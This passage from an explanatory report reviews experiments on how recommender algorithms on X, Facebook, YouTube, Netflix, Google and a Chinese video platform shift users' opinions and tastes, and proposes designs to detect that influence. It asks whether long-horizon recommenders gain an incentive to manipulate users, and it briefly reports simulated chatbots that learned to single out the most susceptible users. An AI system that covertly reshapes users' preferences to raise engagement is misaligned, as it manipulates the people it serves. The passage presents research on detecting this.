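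Whoever makes these choices largely decides the outcome. A platform that took its existing feed as the baseline would find that it had used none of its budget. A regulator would have less reason to pick a convenient baseline but would depend on the platform for data. Legal bans on manipulation require similar judgements about what counts as normal influence.

Users could set some of the limits themselves. Someone learning French could allow a large change in their taste for French novels and almost none in their taste for betting. The flamenco fan and the betting fan could then give different instructions about changes that look identical in the logs. But both would still have to trust the platform's estimate of how their tastes would have developed without its recommendations.

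## Independent feed experiments on X and YouTube, and Meta's 2020 election study

A limit on how far a recommender may shift its users' preferences is useful only if someone can measure the shift. Several research teams have tried to measure this by changing what people see on a platform and surveying them afterwards. They mostly ask about politics, where survey researchers have long experience.

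### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The other used an algorithm that reordered those posts, left some out and added posts from accounts they did not follow. This choice let Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) run the experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without X's cooperation.

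Through the polling company YouGov, the researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. They asked which feed each person already used, then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds. Participants could earn $3 for completing surveys at the start and end and staying on their assigned feed in between, for seven weeks on average. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 85% said they had kept to their feed always or most of the time.

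About three-quarters of the participants started on the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and the rest started on the chronological feed, so the random assignment created two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed switched it off.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
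|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

People who switched the algorithm on became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

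Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which reduces the risk of finding an effect by chance because many questions were tested. Switching the algorithm on moved the index by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would move someone from the median to roughly the 55th percentile.

Switching on the algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, or on affective polarisation (how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other). Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks. The changes in opinion seem to have come from Republicans and Independents and hardly at all from Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

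Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index moved by 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction. The two results are unlikely to differ only because one reached statistical significance and the other missed it. The switch-off experiment was three times as large as the switch-on experiment, and its result implies a confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had simply reversed the effect of switching on, the index would have moved by −0.12, far outside that interval.

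### The accounts people started to follow

To explain the difference, Gauthier and colleagues compared the posts in the two feeds. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. Conservative posts were 20% more likely to appear there than in the chronological feed, and liberal posts were 3% more likely. Posts from political activists were 27% more likely to appear, while posts from news organisations were 58% less likely.

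Some people who switched the algorithm on then followed accounts it had shown them. Among participants who shared their account names, those who switched it on were more likely than the comparison group to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

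Following an account changes the chronological feed too. Gauthier and colleagues compared the two groups' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment, whichever feed people were using. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher for those who had switched the algorithm on. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, they would still have seen much of what the algorithm had introduced them to.

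The table contains further evidence for this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on had similar results to those who had used it throughout. For example, 40.9% of the first group and 41.0% of the second had a negative view of Zelensky. We would expect this if most of the algorithm's effect occurs early and then lasts. But the two groups had originally chosen different feeds, so they might have been similar for other reasons.

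Gauthier and colleagues did not test persistence directly, which would have meant returning the newly exposed users to the chronological feed and surveying them again some months later. They therefore have good evidence that users changed which accounts they followed, but only indirect evidence that the changes in their opinions would have lasted. Experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) also note that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over longer periods.

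The people in the two experiments may also have differed in how they respond to a feed. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences left the results much the same, but the survey data did not include people's reasons for changing the default. Gauthier and colleagues mention that a desire for control, for example, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to it.

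### Does this explain Meta's null result?

Before the X experiment, the main evidence on feed algorithms and political attitudes came from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report the feed experiment in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the researchers recruited participants in August 2020 through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. They then moved a random group to a chronological feed and left the others on the usual algorithm.

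People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content there. Over three months, though, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. A companion experiment removed all reshared posts from people's feeds, which greatly reduced the political news they saw. It drew on 23,000 Facebook users and also found no change in individual political attitudes, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

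The experiment on X undermines the conclusion many readers drew from Meta's results, that feed algorithms have little political effect. Switching X's algorithm on had a political effect but switching it off had none, and Meta's researchers tested only switching an algorithm off. If Facebook's algorithm had already influenced whom people followed and what they thought, a chronological feed would have kept showing them posts from the same accounts.

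But people would also have kept their opinions if Facebook's algorithm had never influenced them. The X experiment therefore shows only that Meta's null result cannot distinguish lasting influence from no influence.

The two algorithms may also have worked differently. X's algorithm showed people more political posts than the chronological feed did, whereas Facebook's and Instagram's showed fewer. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reports two other changes on Facebook. With the chronological feed, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8% and uncivil posts fell by 43%. Both had been rare to begin with, so in every 100 posts a typical user saw about two more from untrustworthy sources and one or two fewer uncivil ones. Changes that small might have had little effect on opinions even if earlier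 use of the algorithmic feed had no lasting effect.

Gauthier and colleagues find some support for their explanation in experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, since leaving also removes posts from the accounts they followed. A 2018 experiment reduced political polarisation. A 2020 experiment appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance. But leaving a platform also changes how people spend their time and where they get news, so these effects may have little to do with the algorithm.

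*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, a study of Twitter, raises a different problem with the Meta experiment. Algorithms may influence people indirectly by rewarding certain kinds of posts, which leads users to write more of them. Someone with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned what the algorithm promotes. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand individuals, such as Meta's or the one on X, cannot measure this effect, because the effect reaches both the treatment and control groups.

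The cleanest way to settle this would be to assign people to a feed at random when they open an account, before they have followed anyone or been influenced by the algorithm. Outside researchers would struggle to find enough new users, so this experiment would probably need a platform's help or legal access to its data.

### Re-ranking hostile posts

Switching from a platform's algorithm to a chronological feed changes many things at once, whereas Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, published in *Science* in 2025, describes their browser extension, which intercepts a person's algorithmic feed on X, sends it to a server and displays it in a new order.

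The server used a language model to check each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as animosity towards the other party or support for partisan violence. It labelled a post hostile if it found at least four of them. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the recipient's political leaning, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

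In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the study. After three days of normal use and a week of re-ranking, they rated how warmly they felt towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.11 points higher than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more gave ratings 2.48 points lower than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues estimate that Americans' feelings towards the other party have been cooling by about this much every three years.

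Most participants didn't notice any effect of the extension on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Ratings moved by about the same amount in both groups, which is harder to explain, because the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its controls while the second saw only 23% more. The inserted posts may have been unusually prominent, or one of the estimates may be far from the true value. The confidence intervals are wide enough that one true effect could be several times the other.

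Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks of X's own algorithm, which was not designed to target hostility, did not noticeably change users' feelings towards the other party in 2023. Piccardi and colleagues did change those feelings in a week, by re-ranking the posts they thought most likely to cause hostility. Affective polarisation can therefore respond to a feed.

The effects on emotion faded quickly. When the extension asked people about their emotions while they were scrolling, those shown fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness, and those shown more reported more of both. Neither difference was significant in the survey after the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings towards the other party only up to the day after re-ranking ended, so the change in those ratings may also have faded soon afterwards.

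### Short sessions on an imitation of YouTube

YouTube has faced a stronger accusation than X or Facebook, that its recommendations lead people towards ever more extreme videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, recruiting 8,883 people across four experiments. They built a website that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and based its recommendations on YouTube's own.

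In the first three experiments, each participant started with one video and chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. A random half of participants got two recommendations that agreed with the previous video's political side and two that opposed it, while the rest got three that agreed and one that opposed. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again immediately after.

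The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly moved their opinions. Among conservatives, the share of chosen videos that were liberal was about 12 percentage points lower with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones. Among liberals, it was about 6 points higher. On an opinion index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the slanted recommendations had a significant effect in only two of the comparisons, with shifts of 0.03 and 0.05, both in the same experiment on the minimum wage.

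Liu and colleagues could detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on this index, so larger effects on most groups are unlikely. Their survey could also detect changes in opinion, since moderates who got slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative if they started with a conservative video than if they started with a liberal one.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that a series of increasingly extreme videos radicalises viewers. Participants watched a fixed sequence about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalating sequence had no more effect on their opinions than the constant one. Liu and colleagues also found little sign of escalation in YouTube's real recommendations, where extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

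These results are strong evidence against rapid mass radicalisation on these two issues, but much weaker evidence about how a recommender affects someone over months. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and the recommendations did not adapt to the person's viewing history. Liu and colleagues defend the short session by pointing out that the persuasion experiments they reviewed had a median exposure of 101 seconds, and that many found effects. But those experiments mostly tested a single message, whereas the worry about recommenders is that they might change people through many small influences, each too weak to notice.

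### Bots that copy real viewers

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used longer viewing histories and no human participants. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, they try to separate what YouTube recommends from what its users would choose. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a sequence of 120 videos that a real person watched, from a panel that records Americans' browsing.
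2. Create four YouTube accounts run by software, and have all of them watch the first 60 videos, so that YouTube learns the same tastes for each.
3. Have one bot continue with the videos the person really watched. Have the other three follow YouTube's recommendations instead, each by a simple rule, such as always playing the video at the top of the sidebar.
4. Compare how partisan the two sets of videos are.

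The experiment used 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right content. On average, bots that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real users had watched. This moderating effect was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos after the bots had watched about 30 moderate ones, but the homepage still recommended a few after 90. A recommender that adapts this quickly is unlikely to keep someone watching far-right videos after their interests have changed.

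Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots to measure exposure to recommended videos. Bots have no opinions to change, so the method cannot show whether a person who watched those videos would have come to want more of them.

The method can also miss preference shifts that have already happened. Suppose YouTube's recommendations had strengthened someone's taste for far-right videos in 2018 but had become milder by 2022. The first bot would copy the person's far-right viewing, the others would get the milder recommendations, and the researchers would attribute the whole gap to the person's own preferences. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm, but the people whose viewing histories they used might have been on the platform for years before that.

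### How many people an experiment needs

An experiment that finds no effect rules out only effects large enough for it to detect. When researchers split n people into two equal groups, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error of about 2/√n, measured in standard deviations of whatever they are studying. By the usual convention, an effect is reliably detectable if the experiment would have an 80% chance of finding it at the 5% significance level. That requires the effect to be 2.8 standard errors, so the smallest reliably detectable effect is

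2.8 × 2/√n = 5.6/√n

For 5,000 people, this is 0.08 standard deviations. The next table applies the formula to several experiments, treating each as if it had two equal groups. The last row covers the live test of RecoMind, Pinterest's session-level recommender, which measured only behaviour.

| Experiment | People | Smallest reliably detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | 529 | 0.24 |
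| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 727 | 0.21 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | 1,206 | 0.16 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | 3,759 | 0.09 |
| Meta, reshared posts removed | 23,000 | 0.04 |
| Pinterest, session-level recommender | 40 million | 0.0009 |

Researchers can detect smaller effects than the formula suggests by adjusting for how participants differed before the experiment. The confidence interval that Gauthier and colleagues report for their index implies that this adjustment lowered their detection limit for switching the algorithm on from 0.16 to about 0.12, which is also the size of the effect they found.

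The switch-on experiment is better evidence that the algorithm had an effect than that the effect was 0.12, which is right at the limit of what the experiment could reliably detect. Only an estimate above about 0.085 would have been statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.06, fewer than a third of attempts at the experiment would have produced a significant result, and every significant estimate would have exaggerated the effect. Gauthier and colleagues did not formally calculate a sample size in advance and recruited as many people as their budget allowed.

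The same applies to Piccardi and colleagues, even though they used pilot studies to plan their sample size. Their confidence intervals imply that they could reliably detect changes of about 3 points on the 100-point scale, but the changes they found were smaller, at 2.11 and 2.48 points. Both experiments gave significant results, in opposite directions as predicted, which makes a fluke less likely, but the true effect could easily be half as large as these estimates.

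Smaller effects quickly become too expensive to study, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations takes about 314,000 people, and paying each of them $3, the rate in the X experiment, would cost over $900,000. Testing the effect of switching the algorithm on requires people who start with the chronological feed. Only a quarter of the participants on X did, so researchers would have to recruit about 1.3 million people to get 314,000. Liu and colleagues had trouble finding even the few thousand they needed for each experiment, and believe they came close to the most people that online survey companies can supply for such long studies.

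An average shift of 0.01 standard deviations can still matter, because a recommender could produce it by shifting 5% of its users by 0.2 standard deviations and leaving the rest unaffected. Williams and colleagues' chatbots similarly learned in simulation to single out the 2% of users who were most susceptible. Researchers could detect such an effect with a small sample if they knew which users to study, but they usually don't.

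Platforms can detect much smaller effects than outside researchers can. With 40 million users, Pinterest could detect a change in engagement about 90 times smaller than the smallest change in attitudes that a 5,000-person survey experiment could reliably detect. A company that picks whichever version of its recommender gets more engagement could therefore select for influence on its users that is too small for outside researchers to detect.

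### Political attitudes as a stand-in for preferences

These experiments all measured political attitudes, not what users prefer to see. The two are related, but one can change without the other. A user can come to distrust Zelensky without wanting to read more about Ukraine, or develop a taste for angry political videos without changing their political views.

Of the outcomes Gauthier and colleagues measured, the accounts people followed come closest to a preference for content, because people chose for themselves what to see in future. But as with content B in the earlier example, following a new account could reflect either a new taste or the discovery of something that satisfies an old one.

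Politics might also be a poor guide to other tastes. If political beliefs are as stable as Farquhar and colleagues suggested, a recommender that hardly changes views on gun control might still change how much someone wants to watch gambling videos. The lack of an effect in Liu and colleagues' sessions would then be little reassurance outside politics. The change in opinions on X would also be more worrying than its size suggests, because political beliefs should be the hardest to change.

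Opposite shifts could also cancel out on a left-right scale. Liu and colleagues avoided this by analysing liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Gauthier and colleagues measured affective polarisation, which would probably have risen if both sides had become more hostile. Neither approach would help with shifts between tastes that have no natural scale, for example if some users moved from cookery to sport and others did the reverse.

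### Influence without a test of the incentive

These studies measure influence, but none compares long-horizon with myopic training. They therefore can't show whether reinforcement learning gives a recommender an incentive to change its users, or whether any system has acted on such an incentive. A chronological feed also differs from X's algorithmic feed in both where the posts come from and how they are ranked, and either difference could have caused the effects.

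A completely myopic algorithm could have produced everything Gauthier and colleagues found. It would show people popular posts, many of which are by conservative activists. Some people would follow those activists and gradually come to agree with them. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, similarly describes the change in attitudes as a possible "by-product of the attention economy". Under Ward and colleagues' definition, such an algorithm would not have intended the change.

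The experiment on X offers weak evidence that changing users also increases their later engagement. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, while switching it off lowered engagement by only 0.06. The two effects should be about equal if the whole gain came from showing people better-chosen posts. If part of the gain came from lasting changes in users, such as the new accounts they followed, that part would remain after the algorithm was switched off, so engagement would fall by less than it had risen. The difference of 0.08 would then estimate how much engagement those changes added. But the estimates are uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance, and they come from groups that had chosen different feeds.

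Other results suggest that a recommender gains little engagement from changing people's politics. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. If hostility did not raise engagement, training a recommender to maximize engagement would give it little incentive to make its users hostile. But the experiment was too small to settle this. People who saw extra hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and even this doubling was not statistically significant.

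In Liu and colleagues' experiments, slanted recommendations changed viewing time but had little effect on opinions. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer when most of the recommendations were also liberal. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less when most of the recommendations were conservative. Liu and colleagues suspect that their "moderates" leaned somewhat liberal. If so, viewing time rose when recommendations matched people's existing tastes and fell when they didn't, which is consistent with the sceptical 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

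To test the incentive to manipulate preferences, researchers would need two recommenders that use the same catalogue and optimize for the same kind of engagement, but plan over different time horizons. They would then survey both groups of users on what they want to see, and check whether the long-horizon group's preferences had changed more and in ways that raised engagement. Pinterest has already run nearly the same comparison on 40 million people, but did not survey them about their preferences.

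## Platforms' own experiments: a sleep reminder, Netflix and Google's advertising tests

A platform can change the feeds of millions of people, log everything it shows them and follow them for months without recruiting anyone. But its recommender keeps learning from users during the experiment. If two groups still behave differently after the experiment ends, the people may have changed, or the recommender may have stored different information about them.

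### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get its late-night users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under thirty seconds telling viewers it was late. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* analyses the campaign, which ran as a randomised experiment from 29 April to 6 May.

The platform ranks videos by a score that depends on the user's profile, the video, and circumstances such as the time of day. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the reminder clips' scores for a random 10% of users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one clip. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so over eight days the campaign directly changed at most one of that user's roughly 3,200 recommendations.

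The researchers followed 100,000 users from each group. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, who could still come across the clips without the bonus. During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more time overall. A separate week-by-week analysis shows that some of the increase outlasted the campaign.

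| Increase in use | Campaign week | Week 1 after | Week 4 | Week 6 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late at night | 13.8% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| Total | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | no clear effect |

The late-night effect is statistically strong in every week. The lasting effect on total use is much less certain, since it is significant at the usual 5% level in only three of the eight weeks after the campaign.

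The researchers call the effects unusually large for such a small change to the feed. If the effect came entirely from people who saw a reminder because of the bonus, a single clip raised their late-night use by 93% during the campaign.

### Did the algorithm change, or the users?

The researchers think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and corrected its estimate when they responded to the clips. In their model, θ is a user's true taste for celebrity content, m₀ is the platform's estimate of it, and ω is the weight that the platform gives to new data. The platform changes its recommendations only if the new data move its estimate by more than some threshold Δ:

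ω·|θ − m₀| > Δ

Suppose the true taste is 0.6, the estimate is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. With ordinary use, ω might be only 0.1, so the estimate would rise by 0.04, too little to change anything. If the response to a reminder raised ω to 0.5, the estimate would rise by 0.2, and the user would keep getting more celebrity content after the campaign.

The model assumes fixed tastes, so it can't show that real users' tastes stayed the same.

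The main rival explanation is that the clips worked like advertisements and made people want more celebrity content. To compare the two explanations, the researchers split the viewing of each content category into two factors:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played

The treatment group's feeds came to include more games, anime and sport, and fewer videos about cars, books and farming. Categories that had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment generally gained more. People also played a larger share of the videos they were shown in almost every category, but the increase was not clearly related to a category's link with celebrities. An advertisement for celebrity content should have raised interest most in related categories, so the researchers conclude that the algorithm had probably learned to match videos to users better.

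They also point out that viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change. It might have risen if the clips had made people more attached to the whole platform.

This evidence makes advertising a less likely explanation, but it does not show whether the algorithm or the users changed. People may play a larger share of recommended videos because the recommendations are better or because they have become keener viewers. Both explanations remain possible because the two groups' feeds still differed after the campaign.

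The timing of the effect also fits a change in habits. Better recommendations should increase use at all hours, but most of the lasting increase came late at night. The recommender takes the time into account, so it may have learned something specific to those hours, or people may have got used to staying up. The researchers argue that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of categories. But people may watch different things at 3 a.m. than in the afternoon, so later bedtimes could change the mix too.

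The changes in the feed are also less certain than they look. The standard error in the daily analysis of total use is what you would expect from 1.6 million independent observations, but the data are eight days each from 200,000 people. With one observation per person, the standard error is about three times as large. The category results also use daily data, so their standard errors are probably too small as well.

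The share of games in the feed was 3.85% higher in the treatment group during the campaign and 3.89% higher over the next eight weeks, which is also odd because the effect on use fell by half. Celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.58% in those eight weeks. A permanent update to the algorithm could explain the steady difference in games, but so could a treatment group that happened to include more gamers from the start. The reported checks that the groups were similar cover demographics and time spent on the app, but not the categories people watched.

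The platform could have distinguished between the explanations by resetting the profiles of a random half of the treatment group to their pre-campaign state. If the extra late-night use disappeared in that half but continued in the other, the stored profiles would be responsible. If it continued in both, the users had probably changed.

### What Netflix's experiment measured

On Netflix, it is hard to tell whether people watch a film because they like that kind of film or because it is at the top of their homepage. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, separate the two with a choice model. User i's score for title j on day t is

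u(i, j, t) = A(i, t)·B(j) + β(j) + ε

Here A(i, t) represents the user's tastes, which the model estimates from their viewing history, B(j) represents the title's characteristics, and ε is random variation. The term β(j) is a bonus the title gets only while it is among the user's recommendations, and its size depends on the title's position on the homepage.

To check the model, Netflix ran an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each for five weeks. For each group, it picked a category, such as films or unscripted shows, and replaced a random selection of other recommended titles with titles from that category. The researchers then measured where the lost viewing went:

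diversion to title k = change in viewing of k / total fall in viewing of the titles shown less

Suppose some series lose 100 viewings when they are recommended less often. If one film gains 20 viewings, diversion to that film is 0.2. If 30 people watch nothing instead, diversion to not watching is 0.3. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured values.

The experiment is good evidence that display affects choice, but it doesn't show that preferences changed. Someone who watches a film because Netflix moved it up the page may have the same tastes as before. They may not have known about the film, or may have taken its position as a sign that they would like it. To find a preference shift, Netflix would have to give all the groups the same homepage again and check whether those who had been shown more unscripted shows still chose them more often.

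The model lets tastes change, since A(i, t) depends on what the user has watched. But someone who watches two sports documentaries may have acquired the taste from the first or may always have liked sport. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating these explanations.

They also use the model to simulate other recommenders. Engagement, measured as the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, would fall by 12% if Netflix simply recommended popular titles and by 4% if it went back to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier. These figures are predictions, not results from the eight groups. They suggest that matching titles to tastes is worth a lot to Netflix, which supports the sceptical view that a recommender has more to gain from good matching than from changing people. But the model has no separate term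 for tastes that recommendations created, so it would count serving those tastes as good matching.

A longer Netflix experiment, described in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), may offer a better opportunity to look for lasting effects on what people choose. A control group kept an old version of the recommender while other users received all the improvements Netflix released during the experiment. When such an experiment ends and the control group gets the current version, everyone uses the same software, so Netflix could check whether the two groups' choices still differ.

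### Google's advertising tests

Google used this kind of comparison more than ten years ago to study how people respond to advertisements on its search pages. Its engineers wanted to know whether poor advertisements taught people to ignore advertisements in general, which they called ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe the method:

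1. Divide users into two random groups, treat them identically for a while, and check that they behave alike.
2. Treat the groups differently, usually for about three months, for instance by showing one of them more advertisements.
3. Treat both groups identically again and compare how often they click.

Let E(π, p) be the engagement that policy π gets from users with preferences p, as before. If the groups end the second stage with preferences p₁ and p₀, the third stage measures

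E(π, p₁) − E(π, p₀)

Since π is the same for both groups, any difference must come from the users. An ordinary A/B test can't isolate this quantity.

Google's engineers had considered simply tracking how the gap between the groups changed during the second stage. But the immediate effect of the advertisements also varied with the season and with other system updates, and even small variations could hide the slow change in users. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to correct for these variations with a statistical model.

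The three-stage method gives a result only after months of treatment. To get results sooner, Google gave the new treatment to a fresh random sample of other users each day. These users had mostly seen the old advertisements, so comparing them with the long-term treatment group on the same day showed the effect of past experience. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a similar design in which one group starts the treatment at the beginning of the experiment and another starts partway through. Once both groups are receiving it, any difference between them reflects the length of exposure.

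Google found that users did change. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, following curves of roughly this form:

L(t) = L·(1 − exp(−kt))

Here L(t) is the change after time t, L is the eventual change, and k is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten. If half the change takes 30 days, a one-week test would measure only 15% of it and a three-month test about 88%.

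*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people's willingness to click on advertisements rose or fell with the relevance of earlier ones and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google changed its advertising auction to give quality more weight and cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about half.

These results show that a platform can measure and act on slow changes in its users. They are not evidence that people's preferences changed, because users may only have learned whether Google's advertisements were worth clicking. Google had a financial reason to look for ads blindness, which reduces clicks, but a video platform has less reason to look for changes in taste that increase viewing.

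Hohnhold and colleagues expected much of their method to work outside advertising, but it is hard to find published examples of anyone using it to measure how recommendations change people's tastes.

### A shared test slate

A platform could adapt Google's design by giving one group a long-horizon recommender and another a myopic one for several months, then treating both groups the same. Treating them the same is harder with a recommender than with search advertisements, which depend largely on what the person has just searched for. A feed depends on the user's history, so two groups using the same software would still see different videos, as happened after the sleep-reminder campaign.

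The platform could avoid this by showing both groups the same test items in the same order. In the example of content A and content B, 70% of the long-horizon group would click on B, compared with 40% of the myopic group, who have not seen it before. The recommender's stored profiles would not affect this difference.

The test also changes the people who take it. Once the myopic group has seen B, a second test would show no difference. The platform should therefore use people's first responses, and keep part of each group untested so that it can be tested later.

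The slate should also include items that neither group has seen. Someone who has come to like flamenco should be more likely to choose an unfamiliar flamenco video, whereas someone who has only come to like one singer might not. With a million people in each group and one response from each, the platform could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 percentage points in the click rate of an item that half of them click.

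Test slates need to be rare, because people dislike feeds that ignore their tastes. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment on an Indian video platform that replaced the personalised feeds of two million people with random posts. Over a month, they spent 35% less time on the platform than the control group. One slate at the start of an occasional visit would reduce use far less. The platform already mixes a few random posts into its ordinary feeds to learn what people like, so some of the necessary data may already exist.

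### Profiles that do not carry the treatment over

Between test slates, people still need an ordinary feed. If the platform keeps the profiles it built during the treatment, its recommender will keep showing B to the long-horizon group, which could sustain their taste for B. The platform should therefore restore everyone's profile to its state before the experiment. It should also ignore accounts that people followed during the treatment, since such accounts continued to affect chronological feeds in the experiment on X.

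Restoring profiles once is not enough for a long follow-up, because people who had acquired a taste for B would click on it whenever it appeared, and the recommender would soon learn to show it to them again. To find out whether the taste lasts without this feedback, the platform would have to stop updating some people's profiles for the whole follow-up. Their feeds would get steadily worse, so the platform should do this only for a small random sample. Comparing this sample with people whose profiles keep updating would show how much of a lasting change depends on the recommender.

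The follow-up should last for months, because a difference that disappears within a day may reflect only a passing mood. The sleep reminder's effect on late-night use was still measurable after eight weeks.

### People who leave

If more people leave one group in an experiment than the other, the remaining users may differ between groups even if nobody's tastes have changed. In Kalra's experiment, random feeds reduced activity most among people who had previously seen the most hateful posts. These people were also more likely to leave, and in a survey they reported spending more time on other apps. A platform that looked only at the remaining users could mistake these departures for a change in taste.

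Kalra deals with this by calculating Lee bounds, the highest and lowest effects consistent with the unequal losses. If 90% of the myopic group and 81% of the long-horizon group remain, the platform would remove 10% of the remaining myopic group, so that 81% of each original group is left. It would calculate the effect twice, once after removing the people with the strongest taste for B and once after removing those with the weakest. The true effect on people who would have stayed whichever group they were in should lie between the two results, apart from sampling error.

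The range can be wide. If tastes follow a bell curve, removing the 10% of people at one end shifts the average by about 0.2 standard deviations, more than the 0.12 by which switching on X's algorithm shifted political opinions. Removing 1% shifts it by nearly 0.03. The method also assumes that the treatment affects departures in only one direction, so the bounds could be wrong if a long-horizon recommender keeps some people who would otherwise have left and drives away others. Inviting departing users to rate the test items would therefore be worth considerable effort.

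### Spillover between the groups

The two recommenders can also influence each other if they train on the same data. Suppose the long-horizon recommender has given its users a taste for B. If the myopic recommender trains on those users' clicks, it may predict that its own users like B too and start showing it to them. Both groups would then acquire the taste, and the test would find little difference between them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* says that a similar process likely made its estimates too low, though probably not by much, because only 10% of users were in the treatment group.

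This also happens in practice. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied a test on a large recommender that promoted recent content in some countries but not in others. The more a country without the promotion overlapped in content with the countries that had it, the more its users engaged with the promoted content. Data from the countries with the promotion had apparently influenced recommendations in the others.

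They compare three ways to reduce the problem, each with its own cost:

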